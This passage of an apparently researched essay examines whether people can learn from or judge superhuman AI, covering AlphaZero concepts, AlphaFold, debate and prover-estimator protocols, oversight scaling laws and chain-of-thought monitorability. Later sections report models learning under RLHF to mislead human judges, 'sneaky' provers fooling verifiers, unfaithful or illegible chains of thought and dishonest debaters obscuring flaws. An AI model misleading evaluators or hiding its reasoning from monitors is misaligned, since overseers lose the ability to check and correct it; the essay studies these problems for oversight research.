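3. They searched for weights that gave the chosen continuation at least as high a total as the inferior ones at every step. Among the weights that worked, they took the smallest, which leaves most of them at zero and strips out irrelevant information.

In symbols, the third step is to

minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every step t

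where v is the list of weights, z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ are the network's numbers at step t of the chosen and inferior continuations, and ‖v‖₁ is the total size of the weights, ignoring minus signs. Suppose the network used only three numbers, and they were (5, 2, 7) in the chosen continuation and (3, 2, 9) in the inferior one. The weights (1, 0, 0) give totals of 5 and 3, so they pass. The layers that Schut and colleagues searched have 16,384 numbers each. Some plans work by preventing something, such as the loss of a piece, and for those the inequality is reversed.

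Many of the candidate concepts were ideas people already had, or applied to only one position. To find concepts that could be taught, Schut and colleagues used an early version of AlphaZero that agreed with the finished program on fewer than one in five of the positions that illustrated a concept. They trained this version on some of those positions and tested it on others. It improved far more after training on a concept's examples than after training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.

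The last filter was for novelty. Schut and colleagues tried to rebuild each concept from patterns in grandmasters' games and then from those in AlphaZero's games. They kept the concept only if AlphaZero's patterns always rebuilt it better, which removed another 27.1%. About 17 out of every 1,000 candidates survived both filters.

The researchers had some reason to expect to find new ideas. In one of the network layers they searched, AlphaZero's games varied in 8,269 independent ways and human games in 7,857, about 5% fewer. But this measures only what appears in games, and a grandmaster may understand an idea but avoid it because it is too risky with ten minutes left on the clock.

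### What did the grandmasters learn?

Four grandmasters then took the pupil's place. *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, a post on the chess site Lichess, names them as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, all of whom have held a world title of some kind. Each tried four puzzles on each of three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

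| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |
| All four | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 | +22 |

All four improved, and together they went from 25% correct to 47%. Scores rose on eight concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two, with an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error (a measure of how much the average might vary by chance) of 0.12, which would make the gain about seven times its standard error. But applying the usual formula to their counts of rises, ties and falls gives a standard error of at least 0.3, which makes the gain less than three times its standard error. The gain is probably not due to chance, but the evidence for it is weaker than the reported standard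 error implies.

The lack of a control group is a bigger problem. Schut and colleagues had compared their machine pupils with others trained on random positions, but no grandmaster studied random positions. The players may simply have learned to expect strange answers and distrust obvious ones. Schut and colleagues accept that this is possible, though they think top players are less prone to it because they look for surprising moves anyway. They describe the human study as preliminary and a proof of concept.

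The Lichess post raises another doubt. In one puzzle, the natural move develops White's bishop to a good square. AlphaZero instead attacks with the bishop first and retreats it to that square after Black pushes a pawn to drive it away. The pawn push slightly weakens the defences around Black's king. A few moves later, White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and stand better, whereas the same sacrifice would lose without the pawn push.

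Provoking a weakness is an old idea, and the grandmaster who missed the move surely knew it. The blogger suspects that grandmasters miss such moves because they can't calculate as far ahead as AlphaZero, not because they lack the concept. If so, puzzles would teach them little, and they would need a faster brain to match AlphaZero.

*Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) proposes a different test that could help settle this, in which people predict whether a machine's concept applies to new examples. A grandmaster would look at an unfamiliar position and say whether "superhuman chess concept 23" was present, without having to find the best move. If grandmasters could do this only after being taught the concept, and a control group could not, they would have learned a concept and not just calculated better.

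At best, the grandmasters gained only part of what understanding involves. They could adapt AlphaZero's ideas to new positions about half the time. But nobody has found a good name for the concept behind the bishop puzzle, and Schut and colleagues admit that it isn't clear exactly what its examples have in common. They can say that it relates to gaining space and recapturing pieces, and that AlphaZero gives less weight than people do to the number of pieces it has. A player might learn such a concept by feel, as children learn grammar, and be unable to explain it.

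### Using a model that nobody can follow

Scientists seldom have a program that can give them the right answer to every question, as KataGo can for Go. In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, the philosopher Paul Humphreys (2009) gave the name "anthropocentric predicament" to the problem of how people can understand and evaluate computational methods that exceed their own abilities. Scientists used to rely on their own senses as the final check. Early users of the telescope could test it by looking at a distant ship and waiting for it to reach port, but nobody can check a simulation with billions of steps by working through them in their head.

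Humphreys calls a process "epistemically opaque" to someone who doesn't know everything about it that is relevant to what they can learn from it. San Pedro, another philosopher, notes that most writers treat such opacity as a central feature of computer simulation. It is a problem because machines do only part of science, and people still have to decide what to believe and what to do next.

Emily Sullivan (2022), in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, argues that the usual obstacle to understanding is "link uncertainty", a lack of outside evidence connecting the model to the thing it is supposed to be about, rather than the model's opacity. Doctors already have good evidence that the look of a mole is related to cancer, so a neural network that detects skin cancer from photographs can help them learn about the disease even if they can't follow its workings. Another network guesses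 people's sexual orientation from photographs of their faces. Its accuracy explains nothing without evidence about whether it is picking up anatomy, grooming or the angle of the camera, and publishing every number inside it wouldn't supply that evidence.

According to Sullivan, as Jensen (2026) describes the position in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, a model offers only a "how-possibly" explanation until scientists find such evidence. This kind of explanation shows one way the phenomenon could work, which may not be how it does work.

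Protein structure prediction shows that outside evidence, which Sullivan is right to consider important, isn't always enough for people to understand why something happens. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted shapes from amino-acid sequences in a contest whose organisers had held back the experimental results, and many of its predictions were about as accurate as laboratory measurements. Few models are better supported by outside evidence, but AlphaFold gives the final shape and a measure of confidence without explaining why the chain folds that way.

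In *Current structure predictors are not learning the physics of protein folding* (2022), Carlos Outeiral, Daniel Nissley and Charlotte Deane looked for an explanation of folding in AlphaFold and similar programs. They compared the intermediate shapes the programs produce with experimental evidence about how real proteins fold. These shapes predicted the folding route less accurately than a trivial method based on facts such as the length of the chain. But James Roney and Sergey Ovchinnikov argued the same year that AlphaFold had learned an approximate version of the energy function that determines which shapes are stable. If they are right, the network contains part of an explanation that nobody has yet extracted, much as AlphaZero contained ideas about chess.

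Whether this matters depends on what a biologist wants to explain. If she wants to know why a mutation disables an enzyme, the predicted shape may show her that the mutation blocks the spot where the reaction happens. She can then explain the resulting disease without knowing how AlphaFold arrived at the shape. If she wants to know why proteins fold as they do, she needs to understand the steps AlphaFold took, and she can't read those.

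### From a correct answer to an idea

*On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence*, by the physicist Mario Krenn and colleagues, describes three ways AI could help people understand more. It could act as an instrument that reveals what nobody could otherwise observe, and AlphaFold's shapes fit this description well. It could inspire people by producing something surprising that they then study and generalise. Or it could understand something itself and teach it to them. To test whether a teacher, human or machine, understands a theory, Krenn and colleagues suggest that the teacher explain it to a human student and that a referee then question the two separately. If the referee can't distinguish the quality of their explanations, they would conclude that the teacher understands the theory. In 2022 they knew of no machine that could pass this test.

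Krenn has been inspired in this way himself. He wrote a program to design experiments in quantum optics, and it produced an arrangement for entangling particles of light that he didn't at first understand. He and his colleagues found that it extended a technique from the early 1990s. They worked out the general principle, named it "entanglement by path identity", and used it to design other experiments. Unlike the grandmasters, they could explain the idea to people who had never seen the program's output.

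Physicists had been doing something similar long before AI. 4gravitons' *Science as Hermeneutics* takes its title from a Ted Chiang story in which human scientists can only interpret the discoveries of superintelligent "metahumans". The blogger, a physicist who calculates how likely particles are to collide in various ways, finds this oddly familiar. Physicists can slowly do such calculations with Feynman diagrams, then look for patterns in the answers. The diagrams already contain every pattern, but not in a usable form.

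In the mid-1980s, Stephen Parke and Tomasz Taylor studied collisions that involve six gluons, the particles that bind quarks together. The calculation takes 220 diagrams. For an important class of these collisions, they guessed a formula that fits on one line and works for any number of gluons, and other physicists proved it two years later. The diagrams already gave the right answer, but people understood the collisions much better once they had the formula. However, physicists had designed the diagrams and knew what every line meant. Someone who looks for patterns in a neural network's output starts with much less knowledge of how that output was produced.

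### Do people overrate what they have learned?

People can also think they have learned something from a machine when they haven't. In *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (2024), the anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist Molly Crockett warn that AI could lead scientists to produce more while understanding less. They describe three illusions. Scientists may think they understand a phenomenon more deeply than they do because a tool predicts it well. They may think they are exploring every hypothesis when they are exploring only those AI can test. They may also think a tool is objective when it reflects the assumptions of its makers and its data.

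The paper's argument draws on older psychology research. People who say they know how a zip or a toilet works often rate their understanding lower once they have to explain it, and people tend to feel that they understand something if those around them do. But the paper doesn't measure these illusions of understanding in scientists who use AI, and scientists have more training than most people in noticing what they can't explain.

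An experiment with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey suggests that people can perform better with AI while learning less. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), Hamsa Bastani and colleagues report that students who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher during practice than students who had only their notes and textbooks. On a later exam without the chatbot, they scored 17% lower than those students, but they didn't think they had learned less. Another group practised with a version that gave hints rather than answers. They did about as well on the exam as the students without AI, but thought they had done better.

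In *AI makes you smarter but none the wiser* (2026), Daniela Fernandes and colleagues asked 246 people to solve twenty logic problems with ChatGPT's help. They scored about three points higher than a comparison population but overestimated their scores by about four points. The study tested whether people can judge their results, which is easier to measure than whether they can judge their understanding.

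People don't always overestimate how much they have learned. Shiri Melumad and Jin Ho Yun (2025) had people learn about everyday topics either from a chatbot's summary or from ordinary web links, and then write advice for a friend. Those who used the chatbot wrote thinner advice, but they also felt they had learned less.

In all these experiments, somebody else knew the material, so a teacher could mark the exam and show the Turkish students that they had misjudged their own understanding. If nobody understands a machine's result, nobody can set an exam on it, and an illusion of understanding could last until someone tries to use the idea and fails.

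### Why board games may flatter the prospects elsewhere

In chess and Go, people find out quickly when they have misunderstood something. A professional who reviews two games a day with a program can check about 200 of her own moves daily, while a chemist who waits eight years for each new drug to go through trials might learn only four or five results in a career. Schut and colleagues chose chess partly because its rating system makes it easier to confirm that an idea is useful than it would be in science or medicine.

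The rules of chess never change, and people and AlphaZero share the same board, pieces and definition of winning, so an example position needs no translation. Schut and colleagues taught grandmasters with puzzles, which grandmasters have learned from all their lives. By contrast, a machine's theory of the immune system might use quantities that nobody has a name for, and people might not agree on what counts as a good example of it.

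*Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes a teaching experiment outside games, with much more modest aims. Warren and colleagues taught non-experts to predict blood alcohol levels calculated with the Widmark equation, a standard formula. Some learners saw explanations of what caused each result, and others saw what would have changed it, such as one drink fewer. On new cases, the first group was right 61.4% of the time and the second 63.6%, compared with 59.0% for a control group. Even with a simple formula that experts already understand, the better kind of explanation improved accuracy by only 4.6 percentage points.

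Science may have an advantage over games, however, because nature has often turned out to follow short laws, while a winning chess move may have no reason beyond the variations that prove it wins. If a network predicts a natural phenomenon very well, it may be relying on a regularity that people could learn to state, as Parke and Taylor did when they replaced 220 diagrams with a one-line formula.

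## Can people follow and judge the reasoning of more capable systems?

Go players who thought they had learned something from KataGo could test it in their next game. Someone who receives a machine's diagnosis or a very long program may have no quick test, so she has to examine the reasoning to decide whether to accept it. Research on how weaker judges can evaluate the work of more capable systems is called scalable oversight. Researchers mainly want to use it to train AI systems, because a developer who rewards wrong answers will get more of them. But their experiments also measure how well people can judge reasoning they couldn't have produced.

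### Why judging can be easier than producing

Most people would need a while to find two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051, but they could check in a minute that 83 × 97 = 8,051. Computer scientists formalize this difference using two classes of yes-or-no questions. P contains the questions that a computer can answer quickly, and NP contains those for which it can quickly check a proof that the answer is yes. "Quickly" means that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Most computer scientists think NP is the larger class.

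*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) applies the same idea to people. Someone who couldn't make a robot do a backflip can still see whether it has done one. Other work is hard to judge even when seen. If AlphaZero plays a move in Go, only a player of about the same strength can say whether the move is good. But a second copy of AlphaZero can play out the rest of the game against the first, and a novice can then count the score. The score is evidence about the move, though the novice still doesn't know why the move was good.

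### How a debate works

Irving and colleagues propose treating arguments like games of Go. Two AI systems each answer a question, then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which system said the most useful true things, and that system wins while the other loses.

Irving and colleagues give an example in which two debaters, Alice and Bob, discuss where someone should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska, and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. If Alice has no answer, Bob wins. Each debater has a reason to raise only the point most likely to decide the matter, so the judge never has to compare beaches, prices and weather. The method depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues say experiments will have to test.

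They also prove what debate could achieve in an ideal case, where the debaters have unlimited computing power and the judge is a quick computer program, H. On its own, H can answer questions in P. If one debater can show it a proof, it can answer questions in NP. With more rounds, the answer to a question q is yes if

∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1

In words, Alice can choose an opening statement x₀, and then a response to each of Bob's replies, so that H finds in her favour whatever Bob says. If the number of rounds can grow with the length of the question, debate can settle every question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, even if the computation would take longer than the age of the universe. PSPACE includes perfect play in Go, as long as the rules limit the length of the game.

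One example is counting prime numbers. In a small version, Alice says that there are 26 primes up to 100, when there are actually 25. She has to split the range in two and give a count for each half, and Bob points to the half where her count is wrong. They repeat this until one number is left, and anyone can check whether that number is prime.

| Range in dispute | Alice's count | How she splits it | True count |
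|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 26 | 15 in 1–50, 11 in 51–100 | 25 |
| 51–100 | 11 | 6 in 51–75, 5 in 76–100 | 10 |
| 76–100 | 5 | 2 in 76–88, 3 in 89–100 | 4 |
| 89–100 | 3 | 2 in 89–94, 1 in 95–100 | 2 |
| 89–94 | 2 | 2 in 89–91, 0 in 92–94 | 1 |
| 89–91 | 2 | 1 in 89–90, 1 in 91 | 1 |
| 91 | 1 | | 0 |

The judge doesn't see the last column. She checks that each pair of counts adds up to the one before, then checks that 91 is 7 × 13 and so isn't prime. If Alice had claimed 25 and counted honestly, Bob would have had no false count to challenge. The method also works for large ranges, since a dispute about the first trillion numbers would take only about forty splits.

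The judge has reached the right verdict without learning anything about how primes are distributed. Debate is therefore a way of checking, in this report's sense. It lets the judge assess a claim without understanding all of it.

### Judging words one doesn't understand

The same method could settle a dispute about a proof thousands of pages long. Irving and colleagues imagine a judge who knows no category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics. Both debaters accept that the free functor is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, and that forgetful functors and left adjoints are unique. One of them, Alice, denies that the free functor is unique. The judge doesn't know what these things are, but she can still see that Alice is wrong, because the argument has the same form as "the town has only one mayor, and everyone has only one birth mother, so only one person is the mayor's birth mother".

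Irving and colleagues expected this example to make readers uneasy. They ask whether people can reliably check inferences full of words they don't know, and whether a debate could run to a hundred statements when the judge can follow only three at a time. They also point out that people often reason with concepts nobody can reduce to formal rules. A debater might need a method of reasoning that is new to the judge, and would first have to convince her that it is sound.

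The paper's own experiment couldn't answer these questions because the judge was a program. The program had to recognise a handwritten digit from six pixels. When the pixels were chosen at random, it was right 59.4% of the time. When an honest debater and a liar took turns choosing them, the honest debater won 88.9% of the time.

### When nobody can find the flaw

Bob won the argument about primes because he could count the primes in every range. In 2020 Beth Barnes described the obfuscated-arguments problem, in which the honest debater knows that an argument is wrong but can't find the mistake. The problem occurred in her experiments as well as in theory.

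Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, explain obfuscation with an example about factors. Take a number with hundreds of digits that is the product of two large primes. A quick test can show that it isn't prime, but no one knows a quick way to find its factors, and some encryption relies on that. Suppose Alice claims that the number is prime. She divides the possible factors into four ranges and says that none of the four contains a factor. Alice and her opponent, Bob, both know that she is wrong about at least one range, but neither knows which. If Bob challenges a range that contains no factor, he loses, because Alice's claim about that range is true.

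Brown-Cohen and colleagues change the rules so that Bob doesn't have to find the flaw:

1. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into a few smaller claims.
2. Bob, the estimator, says how likely each smaller claim is to be true.
3. Alice picks one of them and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. They then debate that claim in the same way.
4. At the end, a person judges a claim simple enough to check. Alice gains more the further Bob's probability was from the truth, but only if she named the right direction.

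Suppose that exactly one of the four ranges contains a factor. Bob can give each range a 25% chance of containing it. Alice doesn't know where it is either, so she will probably pick a range without it, and Bob's probability will be off by only 25 points. If she splits that range into four and picks again, he will be off by about 6 points. After another round he will be off by less than 2, so Alice gains almost nothing by hiding a flaw that she can't find herself.

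Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can hold his own in this way against any false argument, on average, with not much more computing power than Alice. The amount he needs rises very steeply with the number of pieces, so Alice can use only a few at a time.

This protection also makes it harder for honest provers to win, because Bob can defeat a correct argument by doubting many of its parts a little. An honest Alice is sure to win only if her argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of its parts cannot change the conclusion much. For example, suppose 400 of 600 studies find that a drug works. Critics would have to overturn 100 of the 400 to remove the majority. If each favourable study has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that the majority disappears is at most 4%.

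Suppose an argument has a hundred steps and needs all of them. If each step has a 1% chance of being wrong, the conclusion is certain to be wrong in the worst case, where exactly one step always fails. Many mathematical proofs have this form. Prover–estimator debate is expected to take less work than checking the whole argument only when the argument is much more stable than these proofs are. Proof assistants are better suited to such proofs because they check every step.

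The protocol therefore rejects some true claims to keep out false ones. An earlier version of the paper defined stability incorrectly, so the theorem needed a correction. Three of the current co-authors found and fixed the mistake.

### What happened when people judged debates

Experimenters need to know the right answers to score the judges. One way around this difficulty is to hide information from the judge. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) asked judges two-choice questions about science-fiction stories that only the AI debaters could read. The debaters could quote from the story, and a tool marked the quotations that really appeared in it. For comparison, some judges questioned a single AI "consultant", which argued for the wrong answer half the time.

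| What the judge had | People's accuracy | AI judges' accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 60% | 48% |
| One consultant | 78% | 54% |
| A debate | 88% | 76% |

People who can read the stories get at least 89% of such questions right, so debate almost made up for not having read them. Judges were also right more often when they were confident. When Khan and colleagues kept only verdicts in which the judge was at least 75% confident, 65% of the questions remained, and the judges got 94% of those right. Letting judges question the debaters during the debate made no difference to accuracy.

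These judges lacked information, but any of them could have understood the story by reading it. Khan and colleagues also warn that without verified quotations, a dishonest debater could invent another story.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, also tested gaps in ability, using nine sets of questions that included mathematics, logic and science. Weaker language models stood in for human judges. Debate beat consultancy on every set, but it reliably beat a judge answering alone only when the debaters had a text that the judge couldn't see. When everyone had the same information, one weaker judge gained a little from debate, another showed no clear gain, and the weakest did worse than it did alone.

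Kenton and colleagues also let the consultant argue for whichever answer it thought was right, as an ordinary chatbot does. The judges were just as convinced when it chose wrongly as when it chose correctly. They caught its mistakes much more often when a second system argued against it, but they also rejected more of its correct answers.

People rarely watch two AI systems argue. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) says that the overseer of an AI system in use is often a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer. It also reports that in earlier experiments, many of the human judges' errors arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. Everyday use of AI is therefore closer to hearing from a single consultant, the condition in which judges did worse, than to watching a debate.

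### What later experiments add

By 2026 researchers were testing debate on harder material, in some cases with human judges again. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) describes debates about ten scientific and technological discoveries that take expert knowledge to assess. The researchers compared each judge's answers before and after the debate to separate its effect from what the judge already knew. People's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. If debate made no difference, a result at least this strong would occur by chance about 3% of the time. Debate evidently helps people with difficult science, but these judges still got more than four in ten answers wrong and did far worse than people who judged debates about stories.

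The weaker AI judges in that experiment didn't benefit, so people and AI judges may respond differently to the same debate. Findings from the many studies that use AI judges in place of people, including Kenton and colleagues', may therefore not hold for people.

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) tests an alternative to debate in which two AI consultants try to settle their disagreement step by step instead of trying to win. Compared with debate, this raised the accuracy of the weakest AI judges by 6.3% on average but lowered that of two stronger groups by 3.7% and 2.8%. According to the paper, a weak judge finds it easier to verify an agreed line of reasoning than to decide between two sophisticated arguments, while a stronger judge can learn from the conflict. If people respond in the same way, adversarial debate will become less suitable as the gap between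 judge and debaters grows. However, the consultants' agreement is reassuring only if they don't share the same mistake.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) finds that debate gives weaker AI judges a better basis for rewarding a stronger model than consultancy or the answer alone. The paper also notes that AI-written criticism has helped people find flaws in summaries and code, although the AI critics sometimes reported problems that didn't exist.

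How quickly might oversight fail as machines pull ahead? Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated this from four games between stronger and weaker AI systems. They rated the systems on the Elo scale, on which a chess player with a 400-point lead expects to score about 91%. They then modelled a chain in which a trusted system oversees a slightly stronger one, which becomes the trusted system for the next step. With a total gap of 400 points, they calculated these success rates:

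| Game | Chance that oversight succeeds |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia, a game about detecting hidden enemies | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

The rates fall further when the systems under oversight are stronger. Debate does best by a wide margin, but it succeeds only about half the time, so it can't guarantee much. The exact figures depend on the games and on the model that connects them, and no people took part, so the general pattern is more useful than the numbers. Oversight that works across a small capability gap may fail across a large one, and how soon it fails as the gap grows depends heavily on the task.

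### Training machines to win approval

Developers use people's judgments of a system to train it, so the system being judged keeps changing. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and the developer trains the first model to produce outputs with high predicted ratings. This training may improve the model's answers or only make them look better.

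Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested which of these happened. They hired 35 experienced readers to judge answers about long passages, with three minutes for each answer, and 10 students to judge computer programs, with ten minutes for each program. Both groups judged work by the same model from before and after training, without knowing which was which. For the passages, Wen and colleagues tried two rewards, one that imitated people's verdicts on similar answers and one that imitated the preferences of chatbot users.

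| Task and reward | Wrong verdicts, before → after | Wrong answers accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Passages, verdicts on similar answers | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Passages, chatbot users' preferences | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Training barely improved the models' performance on the tasks, but readers approved of their work more often afterwards. Each question had only two possible answers, and with the first reward, the readers did worse than chance. They used their full three minutes both before and after the models were trained, so they hadn't become lazy.

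The programs show why understanding matters to a judge. After training, the model's faulty programs had fewer separate parts and more tangled logic. The students found them hard to read, so they ran their own tests instead, usually only a few simple ones. One of the trained model's programs passed every test its judge had written but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained model's faulty program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set, but it was clearly laid out and its mistake was easy to find.

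The time limits probably made people look worse at judging answers than they are. A passage was about 5,000 tokens, very roughly 3,700 words, which would take most people around fifteen minutes to read. The models were also small by today's standards, and an automatic score replaced human ratings of the programs during training. But the result doesn't depend on anyone wanting to mislead the judges. When Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for correct answers instead, its wrong answers fooled people far less often.

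### Training machines to be clear

A developer can also reward clarity directly. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, tried this with school mathematics problems. They call a solution legible to someone only if she accepts it when it is right and rejects similar-looking wrong solutions, which is a stricter definition than most people would use.

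Researchers trained a large model, the prover, to play two roles. It earned rewards in the helpful role for correct solutions that convinced a smaller model, the verifier, and in the sneaky role for wrong solutions that convinced it. After each round, the researchers retrained the verifier to tell correct solutions from wrong ones.

The researchers then asked people to judge the solutions under time pressure. As training went on, people judged the helpful solutions more accurately. Surprisingly, training a machine to be clear to a small model also made it clearer to people, who had taken no part in the training. If that holds more widely, developers could make machine reasoning easier to follow without paying someone to read all of it.

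A prover trained only to get the right answer solved more problems than the one trained for legibility, but people found its solutions hard to evaluate. Kirchner and colleagues call the difference in performance a "legibility tax". The legible prover still solved more problems than the model had before training. A hospital might accept the lower performance to get a treatment plan that its doctors can check, but a company racing its competitors might not.

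People in the experiment also became worse at judging the sneaky solutions as training went on, so the process that made explanations clearer also made deception more effective. The method requires problems whose answers the developer already knows, and the people in the study could presumably have solved the school mathematics problems themselves. It may not work as well for a proof that no one understands.

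### Why conviction is weak evidence of understanding

The fact that an answer convinces a judge is evidence that it is right only if she is more likely to be convinced by right answers than by wrong ones. Suppose a machine gives 1,000 answers and half of them are right. A careful judge accepts 400 of the right answers and 100 of the wrong ones, so 80% of the answers she accepts are right. Now suppose the machine becomes more persuasive, and she accepts 475 right answers and 380 wrong ones. She now accepts 855 answers instead of 500, but only 56% of them are right.

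In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI systems with human persuaders, including professional canvassers and world championship debaters, in four experiments covering 18,978 conversations. The AI systems were more persuasive even when the experts chose their own issues, did research in advance, practised for hours and stood to win £1,000 bonuses. In the last experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as canvassers from a fundraising firm at getting people to give real money to Save the Children.

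The AI's advantage seemed to come from producing a lot of information quickly. After coaching, the experts could match an AI system limited to human writing speed and message length. This makes the result less worrying in one way, because people who change their minds after hearing many relevant facts may have learned something. But a listener who receives twenty claims in a minute can't check them all, and may feel well informed just because there were so many.

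Arguments for true claims are only sometimes more persuasive than arguments for false ones. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports experiments in which language models argued for true or false claims. When people weren't confident of their own answer, arguments for false claims persuaded them as well as arguments for true ones. False claims were relatively less persuasive only when people were already confident of the truth. But people's confidence was a poor guide to whether they were right, since 45% of the answers they gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. In an experiment that compared language models with human persuaders, arguing for the truth gave the models less of an advantage than it gave the humans.

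These findings matter most for results at or beyond the edge of human knowledge. People resist a false claim about something they know well, but they have no such knowledge of a discovery that only a machine has made.

Khan and colleagues had found that more persuasive debaters made judges more accurate, which seems to contradict this. The results probably differ because their debaters faced an equally skilled opponent and could quote a text that nobody could alter. When judges heard from only one consultant, more persuasive consultants made them less accurate. Persuasive skill can help a judge when there is an opponent and some solid evidence, but someone asking a chatbot a question usually has neither.

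Even a judge who is right for good reasons may not understand the answer. In the debate about primes, she needed only to know that 91 is 7 × 13. To test her understanding, an experimenter would have to ask her to explain the result or apply it to a new case, but most of these studies only count correct verdicts. The 2026 study of debates about scientific discoveries came closer, because it also measured accuracy on related subtopics, which rose from 50.6% to 58.4%. The paper presents this as a benefit that carried over, but its statistical test gives a p-value of 1.0. The rise is therefore not evidence of a real effect, and people may have learned which answer to choose without learning much about the subject.

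### Reading a machine's working

Many language models write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Anyone can read it, so it seems to be an easier way to follow a model's reasoning than a debate is, but it may leave out important steps. Even a complete set of steps may not be the ones that produced the answer.

*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) scores the legibility and coverage of a model's written reasoning separately, each from 0 to 4. Legibility is whether a person with the user's language skills can follow the text. Coverage is whether the text contains all the steps that someone with the user's expertise would need to reach the same answer. For example, a model asked to multiply 24 by 17 might write "I'll work through this carefully and check my result. The answer is 408", which is easy to read but doesn't show the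 method. If it writes only "240, 168, 408", many readers will be puzzled, but an expert can see that it multiplied 24 by 10 and by 7 and added the results.

Neither score shows whether the model used the steps it wrote. It might have memorized the answer and added plausible working. One test is to change a step and let the model continue. If someone changes 168 to 178 and the model answers 418, it was relying on the text. If it still answers 408, the step may not have affected the answer, although the model may also have corrected the mistake. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) makes a broadly similar comparison between how important the steps in a chain of thought appear and how important they are. As its title suggests, being able to read a model's reasoning doesn't necessarily mean that people can learn from it how the model reached its answer.

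An early experiment showed that models can give false reasons for their answers. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models example questions whose right answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions and wrote plausible arguments for it that didn't mention the pattern. People do something similar when they explain a choice without having noticed what influenced it.

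Written reasoning is more trustworthy when the model needs it to reach the answer. A language model can do only a limited amount of computation for each word it writes. If a problem needs more than that, the model has to write down intermediate results and use them later, much as a person uses paper for long division. If the model could answer a short question without writing out steps, it may not have used the steps it wrote.

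*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), whose authors include researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute, calls the chance to read a model's reasoning "a new and fragile opportunity". It is fragile partly because the text has to be useful to the model but doesn't have to be readable by people. If a developer rewards only correct final answers, the text could turn into a shorthand that people can't read, as the hard-to-follow solutions reported by Kirchner and colleagues suggest.

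People already find some models' reasoning hard to follow. Arun Jose (2025), in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, found that some models wrote nearly illegible reasoning and then gave a perfectly readable answer. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than that of earlier models. Researchers have begun to measure how well readers can follow such reasoning, and *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) examines the case most relevant here, in which the reader is less capable than the writer.

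A developer could reward reasoning that looks clear, but that might produce text that pleases readers while misleading them, the problem Wen and colleagues found. Kirchner and colleagues' method is safer because it rewards a solution only if it is both correct and convincing. It makes solutions easier to check, but it doesn't show how the model found them.

Even an honest and readable chain of thought is a record of work, not an explanation. It can score highly for legibility even if it contains failed approaches and backtracking. A mathematician who read every line would still have to work out which lines mattered and why.

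## What can people do with results they do not understand?

People have always used things they didn't understand, but usually somebody else did. A doctor can't wait for a complete explanation of every drug before she prescribes one, and an engineer can't read every program her company runs. Some machine-made results are different because nobody understands them.

### Taking an expert's word

In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), the philosopher John Hardwig lists things he believes without having the evidence, such as that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car stalls because of its carburettor. He doesn't have time to look into them all, and some may be beyond him. He struggled with first-year calculus and can't read the papers that support relativity. He argues that his belief in relativity is still rational, because he has good reason to think that physicists have good reason to believe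 it. A layperson who insists on thinking for herself about everything will end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs than one who defers to experts.

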